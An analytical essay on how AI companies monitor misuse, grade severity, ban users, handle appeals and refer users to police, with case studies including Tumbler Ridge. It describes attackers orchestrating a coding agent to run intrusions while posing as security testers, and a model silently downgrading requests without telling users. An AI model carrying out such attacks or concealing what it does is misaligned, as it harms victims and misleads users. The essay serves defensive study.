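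The highest-scoring account, at 100, belonged to a suspected state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. The group used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk ones. It had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools so that the model could run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Guru and colleagues call this orchestration and conclude that it now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. Skill is a weaker sign of risk because a model can supply it to anyone who asks, while a system that links the stages of an attack can work through many targets with little human effort.

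The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the numbers make it look. ATT&CK has no entries for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts, and the argument relies heavily on one group. Heavy use of the model also raises the score, so it is partly unsurprising that users who gave the model more to do scored higher. The sample included only banned users, and correlations tend to look weaker when a study leaves out the harmless end of the range. Nobody compared the scores with the damage the users caused.

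A team that puts clumsy users in its lowest severity tier is probably making a mistake. In its September report, Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A reviewer grading such a case should ask whether the model only writes code or also runs it on live systems, how many steps it takes without a person, and how many victims it can reach at once. The user's spelling and knowledge of networking matter much less.

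Orchestration is evidence of severity but only weak evidence of intent, because legitimate security testers build the same kind of system. It may also soon stop being useful, because anyone can now download frameworks that automate the stages of an attack, and Guru and colleagues expect today's high-risk techniques to become ordinary. In their study, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

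### A likely fraud and an unlikely massacre

Suppose a team has time for one more case today. Case A has a 60% chance of being a $10,000 fraud. Case B has a 0.5% chance of being preparation for an attack that could kill 100 people.

If the team ranks cases by confidence, it will put A far above B, because the suspicion about A is 120 times as likely to be correct. CISA's levels would also put B near the bottom, because B is highly unlikely to affect public safety.

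Expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, gives the opposite order. The expected harm is $6,000 for A (0.6 × $10,000) and half a death for B (0.005 × 100 deaths). To put A first, the team would have to value preventing a death at less than $12,000, which hardly anyone would defend.

That seems to settle the matter, but the calculation for B assumes that every preparation leads to an attack and that every attack kills 100 people. Suppose the team values preventing a death at $10 million and makes its assumptions less pessimistic one at a time:

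| Assumptions about case B | Expected deaths | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of preparation, which always leads to 100 deaths | 0.5 | $5,000,000 |
| Only 1 preparation in 10 leads to an attack | 0.05 | $500,000 |
| The average attack also kills 10 people | 0.005 | $50,000 |
| The chance of preparation is also really 0.05% | 0.0005 | $5,000 |

In the last row, B falls below A. Each step changes one guess by a factor of ten, and a reviewer reading a few pages of chat could easily be wrong by that much. People can usually tell 60% from 6%, but 0.5% and 0.05% both feel like "probably nothing".

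Experience doesn't correct these guesses very well. If the team thoroughly investigated 1,000 cases like B and found no planners, it could conclude that 0.5% was too high, since at that rate it should have found about five. But if the true figure were 0.05%, it would have a 61% chance of finding none, and if it were 0.005%, a 95% chance.

A strict ranking by expected harm also puts even the faintest suspicion of mass murder ahead of every ordinary fraud. At ten minutes each, 1,000 such cases would take 167 hours to review, and in that time people would lose money to frauds that were probably real. Users could distort the ranking too, because boasting of a plan to kill a million people multiplies the expected harm by 10,000 without making the user any more dangerous.

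The company should probably use severity to decide how soon an expert looks at a case, and confidence to limit what it does to the user. Case B would then get a short expert review today, which could show that the user is writing a screenplay or raise the chance of a real plan to 20%. The company may already have enough evidence to act on Case A. If A's victim is about to pay, that case could still be urgent enough to handle first.

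### Tier inflation

Reviewers have good reasons to grade too high. A high grade gets a case quicker attention, and nobody wants to be the person who marked a future killer as low risk. Over time the top tier fills up with ordinary cases, and the people handling it can no longer tell which are emergencies.

In security, the worst outcomes are rare even among real attacks. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) uses a survey of organizations hit by denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic to make it unavailable. Fewer than 1% of those organizations suffered the worst consequence, a complete failure of transactions lasting days to weeks. According to the descriptions of CISA's severity levels reproduced on GitHub, incidents should generally follow an expected distribution across the levels.

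A misuse-monitoring team could use an expected distribution in the same way. If a third of last month's cases were in the top tier, a manager should have someone else regrade a sample without seeing the original grades. A fixed quota would be dangerous, however, because during a real surge it would force some serious cases into lower tiers.

Teams also need to lower a case's severity grade as they learn more. *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (Peterson, 2026) describes a crowdsourced score for attacks on industrial systems that lets scorers change their answers at any time, since nobody knows at the start how long a disruption will last. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre grades major incidents from 1 to 5 by their cost and the number of organizations affected, but only after the event (IT Brew, *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity*, 2025). A misuse-monitoring team can't wait that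 long, but it could regrade old cases to find out whether its reviewers tend to exaggerate severity.

### A fixed top tier

A company could instead decide in advance to put every suspected biological or mass-casualty case in the top tier, however weak the evidence. This avoids arguments about whether the chance is 0.5% or 0.05%, and it protects against a tired reviewer who has dismissed forty biology students that week and assumes the next account belongs to another. Mistakes in these cases can be irreversible, while most fraud victims can hope to recover some money. Similar fixed rules already exist. The top category used by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) includes attacks on essential services or national security that lead to loss of life, and it requires an immediate response across government. Anthropic applies stronger protections to any model that crosses a set threshold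 for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The main objection to a fixed top tier is the volume of review. In the example of a company with a million conversations a day, the first classifier produced 5,009 alerts and the second stage reduced them to 109. If 30% of the alerts concerned biology, reviewing those in the top tier would take about 250 hours a day after the first stage, but only five or six after the second. The rule is therefore practical only if good automated checks come first. It also means that strangers read the work of many innocent biologists, and reviewers who find the top tier burdensome may start avoiding the word "biological" in their notes.

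Biology is also a poor stand-in for mass casualties. Someone who wants to poison a relative with a plant toxin is dangerous, but only to one person. An attack on a hospital's computers or a city's water supply could kill many people without involving biology. So the fixed tier should depend on how many people could die, and a case should enter it only after a second check has found some sign of dangerous help or a real plan. After that, low confidence alone shouldn't keep the case out. An expert should be able to remove it within minutes, as long as they record the reason.

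## Playbooks and enforcement

Once a reviewer has graded a case, the team has to decide what to do about the user. SOCs prepare for such decisions with playbooks, so that an analyst on a night shift doesn't have to improvise. A playbook sets out how staff should respond to a case, while a policy sets out what people may not do, and software applies automated rules without human review. Suppose an AI company's policy forbids using its model to write ransomware, and an automated rule blocks any answer that contains ransomware code. The playbook covers how much of the account the reviewer should then read, how much evidence a ban requires, who has to approve it and whom the company should warn.

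Many SOCs also automate routine playbook steps with a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) system, which connects their security tools. *IC-SECURE* (2023), which presents a tool for writing playbooks, separates investigative playbooks, which gather information about an alert, from response playbooks, which act against the threat. Investigative steps are safer to automate, because an unneeded search wastes only a few seconds, whereas a mistaken response can lock out an innocent person.

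### A federal playbook, step by step

US civilian agencies follow CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). The incident playbook covers confirmed malicious activity that is, or could still prove to be, a major incident. It could apply if an agency's SOC found someone using an administrator's account at night to copy files to an unfamiliar server. It doesn't apply when an employee clicks on a phishing email and no compromise results.

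The agency reports the incident to CISA and tries to find out how the attacker got in, which accounts and machines they control, and what they have taken. Analysts save the logs and copy the memory and disks of affected machines, partly because the police may need them as evidence.

The agency then contains the attack by isolating the affected machines, blocking the attacker's addresses, changing administrators' passwords and replacing any keys the attacker may have copied. Some attackers watch the defenders and change their methods, so CISA warns agencies against "tipping off" an attacker. For example, staff should telephone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them. An advanced SOC can also steer the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where analysts can watch the attacker.

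After containing an attack, staff remove everything the attacker left behind, a step CISA calls eradication. They reinstall systems from clean copies, fix the flaw that let the attacker in and reset passwords. Attackers often leave several back doors, so if an agency closes only one, the attacker may return to machines it had already cleaned. If that happens, the analysts contain the new activity and work out again how far the attack reaches.

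During recovery, the agency reconnects the rebuilt machines, tests them and watches for odd behavior. It then holds a "hotwash", a review of how well staff handled the incident, which may lead to new detection rules, more training or clearer responsibilities. The agency sends CISA a completed checklist and a final report, and CISA decides whether to close the case.

A misuse-monitoring team can use most of this, but it has little to eradicate or recover because the attacker has usually installed nothing on the AI company's systems. Any back doors are on the victims' machines, which the company can't clean.

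### Where playbooks fall short

In a survey of 200 security operations staff, 140 said they used playbooks, but there is very little evidence on how well playbooks work. *How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) tested them at two organizations that had none. Twelve employees each wrote two playbooks, one for password guessing from inside the network and one for misuse of a valid account, using two standard frameworks. Most found the frameworks reasonably easy to use, but three outside experts judged about half of the playbooks not detailed enough for real use.

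One of the organizations adopted the best playbooks, and the researchers ran three unannounced exercises there. Experienced technicians used the playbooks successfully, while the only novice struggled. After the playbooks and the arrangements around them were redesigned, two novices did better in the last exercise. But one of them had taken part in both earlier exercises, so practice may explain some of the improvement. With five participants in all, the study provides weaker evidence that good playbooks help than that bad ones are easy to write.

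Playbooks can also be too long. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that they often exceed 40 pages, many of them filled with general security principles. This criticism may be biased, since the paper promotes a competing system that writes plans of two or three pages, but few people would want to read 40 pages during an attack.

Playbooks also go out of date. Kersten and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that many are poorly maintained or cover only generic cases, so analysts use them less than their managers intended. In some SOCs that serve outside customers, the analyst does little more than follow a fixed procedure for each type of alert, which may contribute to burnout. According to *IC-SECURE*, each new security tool can require writing or revising playbooks, and existing ones may be useless against a new kind of alert.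 *SoK* (2026), a review of research on incident response, notes that written procedures make analysts' responses predictable but can leave analysts powerless to do anything the procedures don't cover.

Predictability probably matters more in misuse monitoring than in a SOC, because two customers who did the same thing can fairly expect the same treatment. But the playbooks will go out of date faster, since new models change both what users can do and what the classifiers flag. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers depart from the playbook if they record a reason and a colleague agrees. Reviewers also need advance permission for urgent steps, so that someone working at night can suspend an account without waking a manager.

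### From a refusal to a ban

Misuse-monitoring teams have a range of possible actions, most of which have at least a rough equivalent in a SOC:

| Action | Effect | Closest SOC equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or block a request | The user doesn't get that answer | Blocking a connection |
| Route the request to a weaker model | The user gets a less capable answer | Reducing an account's privileges, or a sandbox if the user doesn't know |
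| Warn | The user learns that they broke a rule | A reminder to an employee; nothing similar for an outside attacker |
| Suspend | The user loses access for a while or until a review | Disabling an account |
| Ban | The user loses access permanently | Deleting an account or permanently blocking an address |
| Ban linked accounts | The user or group loses its other accounts too | Disabling every account the attacker controls |
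| Share intelligence | Other companies and authorities can look for the same people | Sending CISA the attacker's addresses and methods |
| Retrain detectors | The company can catch similar misuse sooner | Writing a new detection rule |

A team should require stronger evidence for harsher actions, because a mistaken ban can cut someone off from months of work, while a mistaken refusal denies them only one answer. But not every user should get a warning before a ban. A warning may be enough for a student who asks for something forbidden out of curiosity, but it would only lead an extortionist to hide better.

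Providers usually share intelligence and retrain detectors when they ban an account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for such activity and sent technical details to partners. The ban stopped one offender from using those accounts, but the classifier and shared details could also help against people who copied the method.

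### Should the user know about a downgrade?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page system card revealed that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development, so a researcher using it to build another AI system might unknowingly get answers from a less capable model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the discovery drew heavy criticism from AI researchers and other users. Within days, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff." It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal.

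Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from catching up with the United States. Some critics objected to the restriction as much as to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI development while everyone else has access.

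A reasonable security argument supports secrecy. If a company tells users every time a safeguard acts, an attacker can reword a request until the notice disappears. A hidden downgrade also resembles a SOC's sandbox, where the attacker keeps working without realizing that the defenders have noticed.

But a SOC puts someone in a sandbox after finding good evidence of an attack, whereas a classifier downgrades whatever it flags. In the earlier example of a million conversations a day, a silent downgrade based on the first classifier would give worse answers in about 5,000 harmless conversations to hinder 9 or 10 harmful ones. The harmless users would have no reason to complain, so the company would hear little about its mistakes. Some would draw wrong conclusions from their work. A researcher comparing models, for instance, might publish Opus 4.8's poor score as Fable 5's. A determined attacker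 could probably detect the downgrade by asking questions that only the stronger model usually gets right.

Companies should therefore tell users when they downgrade a request and give a broad reason, such as "cybersecurity". They don't need to reveal the phrase or score that triggered the downgrade. Secrecy makes more sense for a particular account under investigation, if the evidence is already strong, someone senior approves it, and the approval expires after a few days.

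### A stolen API key

A playbook that tells reviewers to ban any account used in an attack will sometimes punish a victim. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who stole customers' API keys during break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain and probe an online identity company. Anthropic notes that a stolen key is worth money, lets thieves run attacks at someone else's expense, and makes the activity look like the owner's.

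A French-speaking activist described in the same report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software searched public files for exposed keys, tested them and rotated between the ones that worked, so its requests blended in with the real owners' requests.

If an AI company responds to a stolen key by banning the owner's whole account, a retailer might lose its customer-service system while the thief moves on to another key. It is usually better to save the records of what the thief did, revoke the stolen key and let the owner create a new one. A SOC would do much the same, since CISA's containment steps include replacing compromised keys. The company should contact the owner in a way the thief is unlikely to see. The account's registered email address may be a bad choice if the thief has also broken into the owner's email.

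The case gets harder if the owner doesn't answer and something important depends on the key. Suppose a hospital uses it for software that summarizes patients' notes. The AI company could block the thief's network addresses and any request to scan networks, which the hospital's software would never make. It could then give the hospital a few hours to switch keys. But if these blocks fail and the thief is breaking into other organizations, the company should revoke the key at once, because the hospital can presumably write summaries by hand for a day and the other victims may not know they are under attack.

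Replacing a stolen key helps only if the thief can't steal the new one too. Anthropic describes criminals who offered discounted access to AI models and tricked visitors into installing software that stole their login details. After a victim reset an account, the software sent the new login to the thieves. An AI company can't remove malware from its customers' computers, but it can limit what a new key may do until the customer has found out how the old one was stolen.

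Some customers will also falsely blame a thief for their own misuse. Unfamiliar addresses and a sudden change in the type of request support a customer's story, but a dishonest customer could fake both. It seems fair to believe a plausible first claim, restore access with closer monitoring, and be much more skeptical of the next claim.

### A banned user who comes back

Bans work badly if the user can open another account within minutes. In the Tumbler Ridge case, which the next section covers, a banned ChatGPT user opened a second account. Commercial resellers do this on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, they replace each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That network mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers to make detection harder.

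Companies can look for payment cards, phone numbers, devices, network addresses and habits that match those of a banned account. The most useful matches are those that would take an offender time or money to avoid. A network address is a weak match because an offender can change it in seconds with a VPN.

In October 2024 a North Korean group that hides malware in fake job interviews created four accounts with Anthropic, using addresses and web domains that security researchers had already published. Anthropic's software banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The two bans were apparently enough to drive the group away from Claude, but they didn't end the campaign, which outside researchers have linked to more than 140 victims.

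Identity checks can make it harder for banned users to return. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity before using certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Criminals have ways around such checks. A Russian-speaking actor in Anthropic's September report had automated passing identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces, and stored the verified accounts for later use. Identity checks also make innocent users hand over more personal data, so they are easier to justify for the most dangerous capabilities than for help with an essay.

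Base rates affect matching, as they do any other kind of detection. Suppose a million people open accounts in a month and 300 of them are returning offenders. A matching system that recognizes 80% of the offenders and wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 of the other users would flag 240 offenders and about 100 innocent users. If the company banned everyone flagged, about 29% of the bans would be mistakes.

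A playbook for returning users should therefore depend on how strong the match is and why the company banned the original account. If the only link to a banned spammer is a shared network address, the company only needs to watch the new account. If the new account uses the same payment card as someone banned for planning violence, a reviewer should look at it quickly, even before it produces an alert. Banning it automatically could be a mistake, because the new messages may show that the person has become more dangerous and that the company should do more than close the account.

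When a group has many linked accounts, banning them one at a time shows the group which ones the company has recognized. CISA's advice on back doors applies quite well here, so the team should find as many of the accounts as it can and close them together. But the longer the team spends looking, the longer the group can use the accounts.

### Act now or keep watching

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The same group later scored 100 in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing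 defenses, and their software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities while it gathered evidence. It then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier, and published the case in November.

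Anthropic could have waited until it had found every account and then banned them all at once. The early bans probably warned the group that someone had noticed, which gave it a chance to hide or move to another model. But the attackers worked so fast that ten days of undisturbed access could have led to many more break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting into a system, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

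An AI company also loses less evidence by acting early than a SOC does. Switching off an infected server erases anything held only in its memory, so CISA tells agencies to copy the memory first. Banning an account doesn't erase the prompts the company has stored, though it won't have stored any for customers with zero data retention. The company does miss whatever the attacker would have typed next, which might have revealed other accounts or the name of a future victim.

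Investigators have options between a ban and doing nothing. They can warn the organizations under attack while the accounts stay open, or make the model refuse steps that would cause damage. They can also secretly switch an account to a weaker model, which is much easier to justify for a confirmed intruder than for everyone a classifier flags. The weaker model may still be good enough for an attack, though, so the team would have to watch the account constantly and be ready to close it.

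Waiting to act seems justified only when nobody is losing data or money in the meantime and the investigators expect to learn something specific, such as who else is involved. They should also set a deadline for acting, because another day of investigation could always reveal more. When the model itself is breaking into a victim's network, the company should stop the attack first and accept that it may never identify everyone responsible.

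Slow detection can do more harm than a slow response. Anthropic's 2025 threat report describes another Chinese actor, who used Claude in a nine-month campaign against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. Anthropic discovered the campaign through threat hunting, and no playbook could have helped the victims before then.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Companies also ban people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, and in a July update to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) published counts for the first half of 2026. The table combines them with figures from its January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 updates:

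| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In late 2025, Anthropic reversed 3.3% of the bans that users appealed. The error rate for all bans could be higher or lower, because there were about 28 bans for every appeal and people who appeal may differ a lot from those who don't. An innocent person has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with a dozen other accounts, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But many innocent people may open an account elsewhere because it is less trouble, and their wrongful bans would never be counted.

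The figures are compatible with very different error rates. If every reversal was correct and no other bans were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned 1,700 accounts, or about 0.12% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 47,000. The true number could be higher, because reviewers may uphold some wrongful bans on appeal. Some reversals may be second chances for people who did break the rules, and some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period.

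The totals also combine very different users. Anthropic bans people both for breaking its usage policy and for using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer the service. If a reseller loses 20,000 fraudulent accounts and appeals none of the bans, the overall error rate falls, but an ordinary customer is just as likely to be wrongly banned.

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold, and reversals, which restore access to banned users, rose almost 25-fold to 42,000. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more generous on appeal. Re-reviewing a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, would help separate these explanations.

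SOCs rarely have to worry about appeals. When a SOC blocks an outside address that keeps scanning its network, it owes the owner no explanation, and usually nobody asks for one. If it locks out an employee by mistake, the employee can call the help desk and may be working again within the hour. Managers and the human resources department normally decide whether to fire someone, following their own procedures.

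An AI company's customers have usually done it no harm, and they may have paid for the service or need it for their jobs. The company also has some legal duties toward them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on its moderation and complaint handling for certain features of Claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), both automated detection and user reports can lead to action in those features.

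For an appeal to be fair, the company must tell the user roughly which rule they allegedly broke and have someone other than the original reviewer decide. It can withhold details that would help an offender avoid detection. If the suspected offense is minor, the company could restore access during the appeal, since a few more days of spam do little harm. If it suspects preparation for an attack, it should keep the account closed, but a fast decision is then more important because the user may be innocent.

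## Reporting users to police and other authorities

A company can't undo a referral to the police or another outside authority, whereas a case escalated internally goes to a colleague who can still decide that nothing is wrong. After a referral, officers may question the user, search a home or keep a file for years, and the company may never hear what happened.

SOCs also report to outsiders, under rules developed over many years. Those rules are a good model for an AI company when a user attacks computers, but a much weaker one when a user may be about to attack people.

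### What a SOC reports

A company that suffers a data breach often has a legal deadline for reporting it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, it has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people whose data it exposed. CISA gives federal agencies one hour to report. Organizations can meet such short deadlines because the first report can be incomplete and they can correct the details later.

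Warnings to victims are more often voluntary. In 2023, CISA began alerting organizations when it learned that a ransomware group had entered their networks, so they could act before the attackers locked their files. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where members such as banks exchange attackers' addresses and methods.

An AI company can use nearly all of this in hacking cases. Anthropic was reporting an event when it told organizations that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude against them. The victims could check the warning against their own logs, and a mistaken warning would have wasted only some of their time.

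When a reviewer reads a conversation about shooting people, there is usually no event to report yet. The company would be reporting a person for what he or she wrote, based on a prediction, and the user suffers if that prediction is wrong. A 72-hour deadline also has no obvious starting point, because a reviewer doesn't discover a future crime the way an analyst discovers a stolen database. The company could still set itself a deadline for deciding whether to report, such as one day after a case reaches the top severity tier.

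### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained this in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

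About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw the logs as a possible sign of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

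Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. At least 25 other people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. When OpenAI found the second account, it gave that to the police as well.

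In her February 26 letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the first account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of returning offenders. That spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts.

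Families and victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California in April. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed more on September 2. Harrison Dupré (2026) counted 30 new ones in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. British Columbia's government sued on September 21. Three news reports give the main allegations and OpenAI's replies: Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

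| Allegation | Who makes it | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff recommended telling the police, and company leaders overruled them | The September 2 plaintiffs; British Columbia, which names Altman among those leaders | The account did not meet the threshold for a referral |
| The decision belonged to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | The September 2 plaintiffs | "Absolutely false": Lehane took no part in the original decision, and the investigators don't report to him |
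| OpenAI put its reputation ahead of the danger | The September 2 plaintiffs | It is "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritize safety |
| Updates in fall 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content | Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases | The plaintiffs quote selectively; ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times |

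British Columbia's claim that leaders overruled the safety team relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. No court has yet ruled on whether any of these allegations are true.

### Detection, threshold or authority

In June 2025, software flagged the first account and people read it. Detection failed with the second account, at least in that OpenAI didn't recognize a user it had banned. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of both accounts, found discussions of firearms and explosives and long fantasies about mass killings. He asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer (interview in Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

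OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals in defense of ChatGPT's behavior, but they also raise doubts about its monitoring. One refused request is weak evidence of intent, but hundreds from the same person are much stronger, especially if they are about violence. If a large share of the 1,800 came from the second account, even a system that only counted refusals should have flagged it for review.

OpenAI says the threshold was too high. Its statement that it would refer the account today supports this, but only weakly, because it was made after the massacre. A fairer test would be to mix this account with others that OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and have reviewers who don't know what happened next apply the new criteria. The change would look like a clear improvement if they referred this user and 50 others, but it would be much harder to judge if they referred 5,000 others.

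O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so the company may well have loosened them before the attack. It apparently didn't apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. SOCs often run a new detection rule on old logs to find attackers who are already inside. If OpenAI had done the same with its old violence cases, it might have referred Van Rootselaar to police in time.

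The third possibility is that the wrong people made the decision. If the safety staff thought the case met the written threshold and someone in another department overruled them, loosening the threshold wouldn't fix the problem. But if the staff thought the threshold itself was wrong, the managers may only have been following the company's rule. The public evidence doesn't settle this. The plaintiffs don't fully agree on who decided, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a specific denial about Lehane that didn't identify who made the decision.

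So the missed second account and the high threshold are fairly well established, while the claim about decision authority is unproven. After an incident like this, a SOC would hold a review like CISA's hotwash. It would first build a timeline, and then ask questions such as:

- Which messages had the reviewers read when they made the decision, and did they look at the whole account?
- What did the written criteria say in June 2025, and which employees thought the case met them?
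- Who made the final decision, and did that person record a reason for disagreeing with the staff?
- What did the second account have in common with the first, and why did the matching system miss it?
- Did anything flag the second account, and if so, how long did the alert wait?
- Did anyone reopen old cases when the criteria changed?

O'Leary's letter only partly answers these questions. Lawsuits make a fuller answer less likely, because anything OpenAI publishes could become evidence against it. Companies therefore have good reason to also do this kind of review after near misses, when nobody is suing.

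### What changed in the criteria

OpenAI's criteria now allow it to refer a user to the authorities even if the user never states the target, means and timing of an attack. A rule that required all three would be easy to apply and would protect people who are only venting, but it would miss most people who plan an attack without typing out the whole plan.

Suppose each of the three details appears in half of real planners' conversations, and in 5% of the conversations of harmless people who write about violence. Suppose also that the details appear independently of each other. The table shows how many people each rule would catch:

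| Rule | Planners referred | Harmless people referred |
|---|---|---|
| All three details | 12.5% | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| At least two | 50% | 0.725%, or about 1 in 138 |

The looser rule catches four times as many planners but refers 58 times as many harmless people. OpenAI doesn't count details in this way, and the experts who help it with difficult cases may do better than either rule. But they face the same trade-off, and outsiders can't check how well they handle it.

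The criteria still include the word "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, and few people would call that imminent. Since OpenAI says it would now refer the account, it must be reading the word quite loosely, or treating a person's general state as a sign that violence could come at any time. Either might be sensible, but a user who reads OpenAI's policy would have trouble predicting what could lead the company to call the police.

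### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times from July to September 2026, a figure it disclosed on October 30. Even if ChatGPT had only 200 million users, that would be about one referral per million users in three months. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The number therefore can't show whether the new criteria led to more referrals, or whether the referrals were right.

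OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

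The referral may have saved a child's life, but a man who denies the accusation also spent almost eight weeks in custody. The case is weak evidence about the 200 referrals in particular. If he left custody on August 13 after 54 days, he entered it around June 20, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began.

The lawyer's objection seems right whether or not the man is guilty. The model's answers can show whether it encouraged a fantasy, and whether the user was responding to a suggestion or making one. A company that refers a user should send both sides of the relevant conversation and state plainly what it doesn't know.

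### What happened with the CyberTipline

OpenAI reports suspected child sexual abuse far more often than violence. It made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline between January and June 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. The CyberTipline is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that passes reports on to the police. The rise could reflect more users, more uploaded images or better detection, as well as more abuse.

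That is about 700 reports a day, compared with slightly more than two police referrals a day for violence. The difference is partly legal, because US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and fines those that don't. It doesn't require them to look for it. The decision to report is also easier, because an image can be illegal in itself, while a violent conversation is usually legal. Software can also often match an image to a known one.

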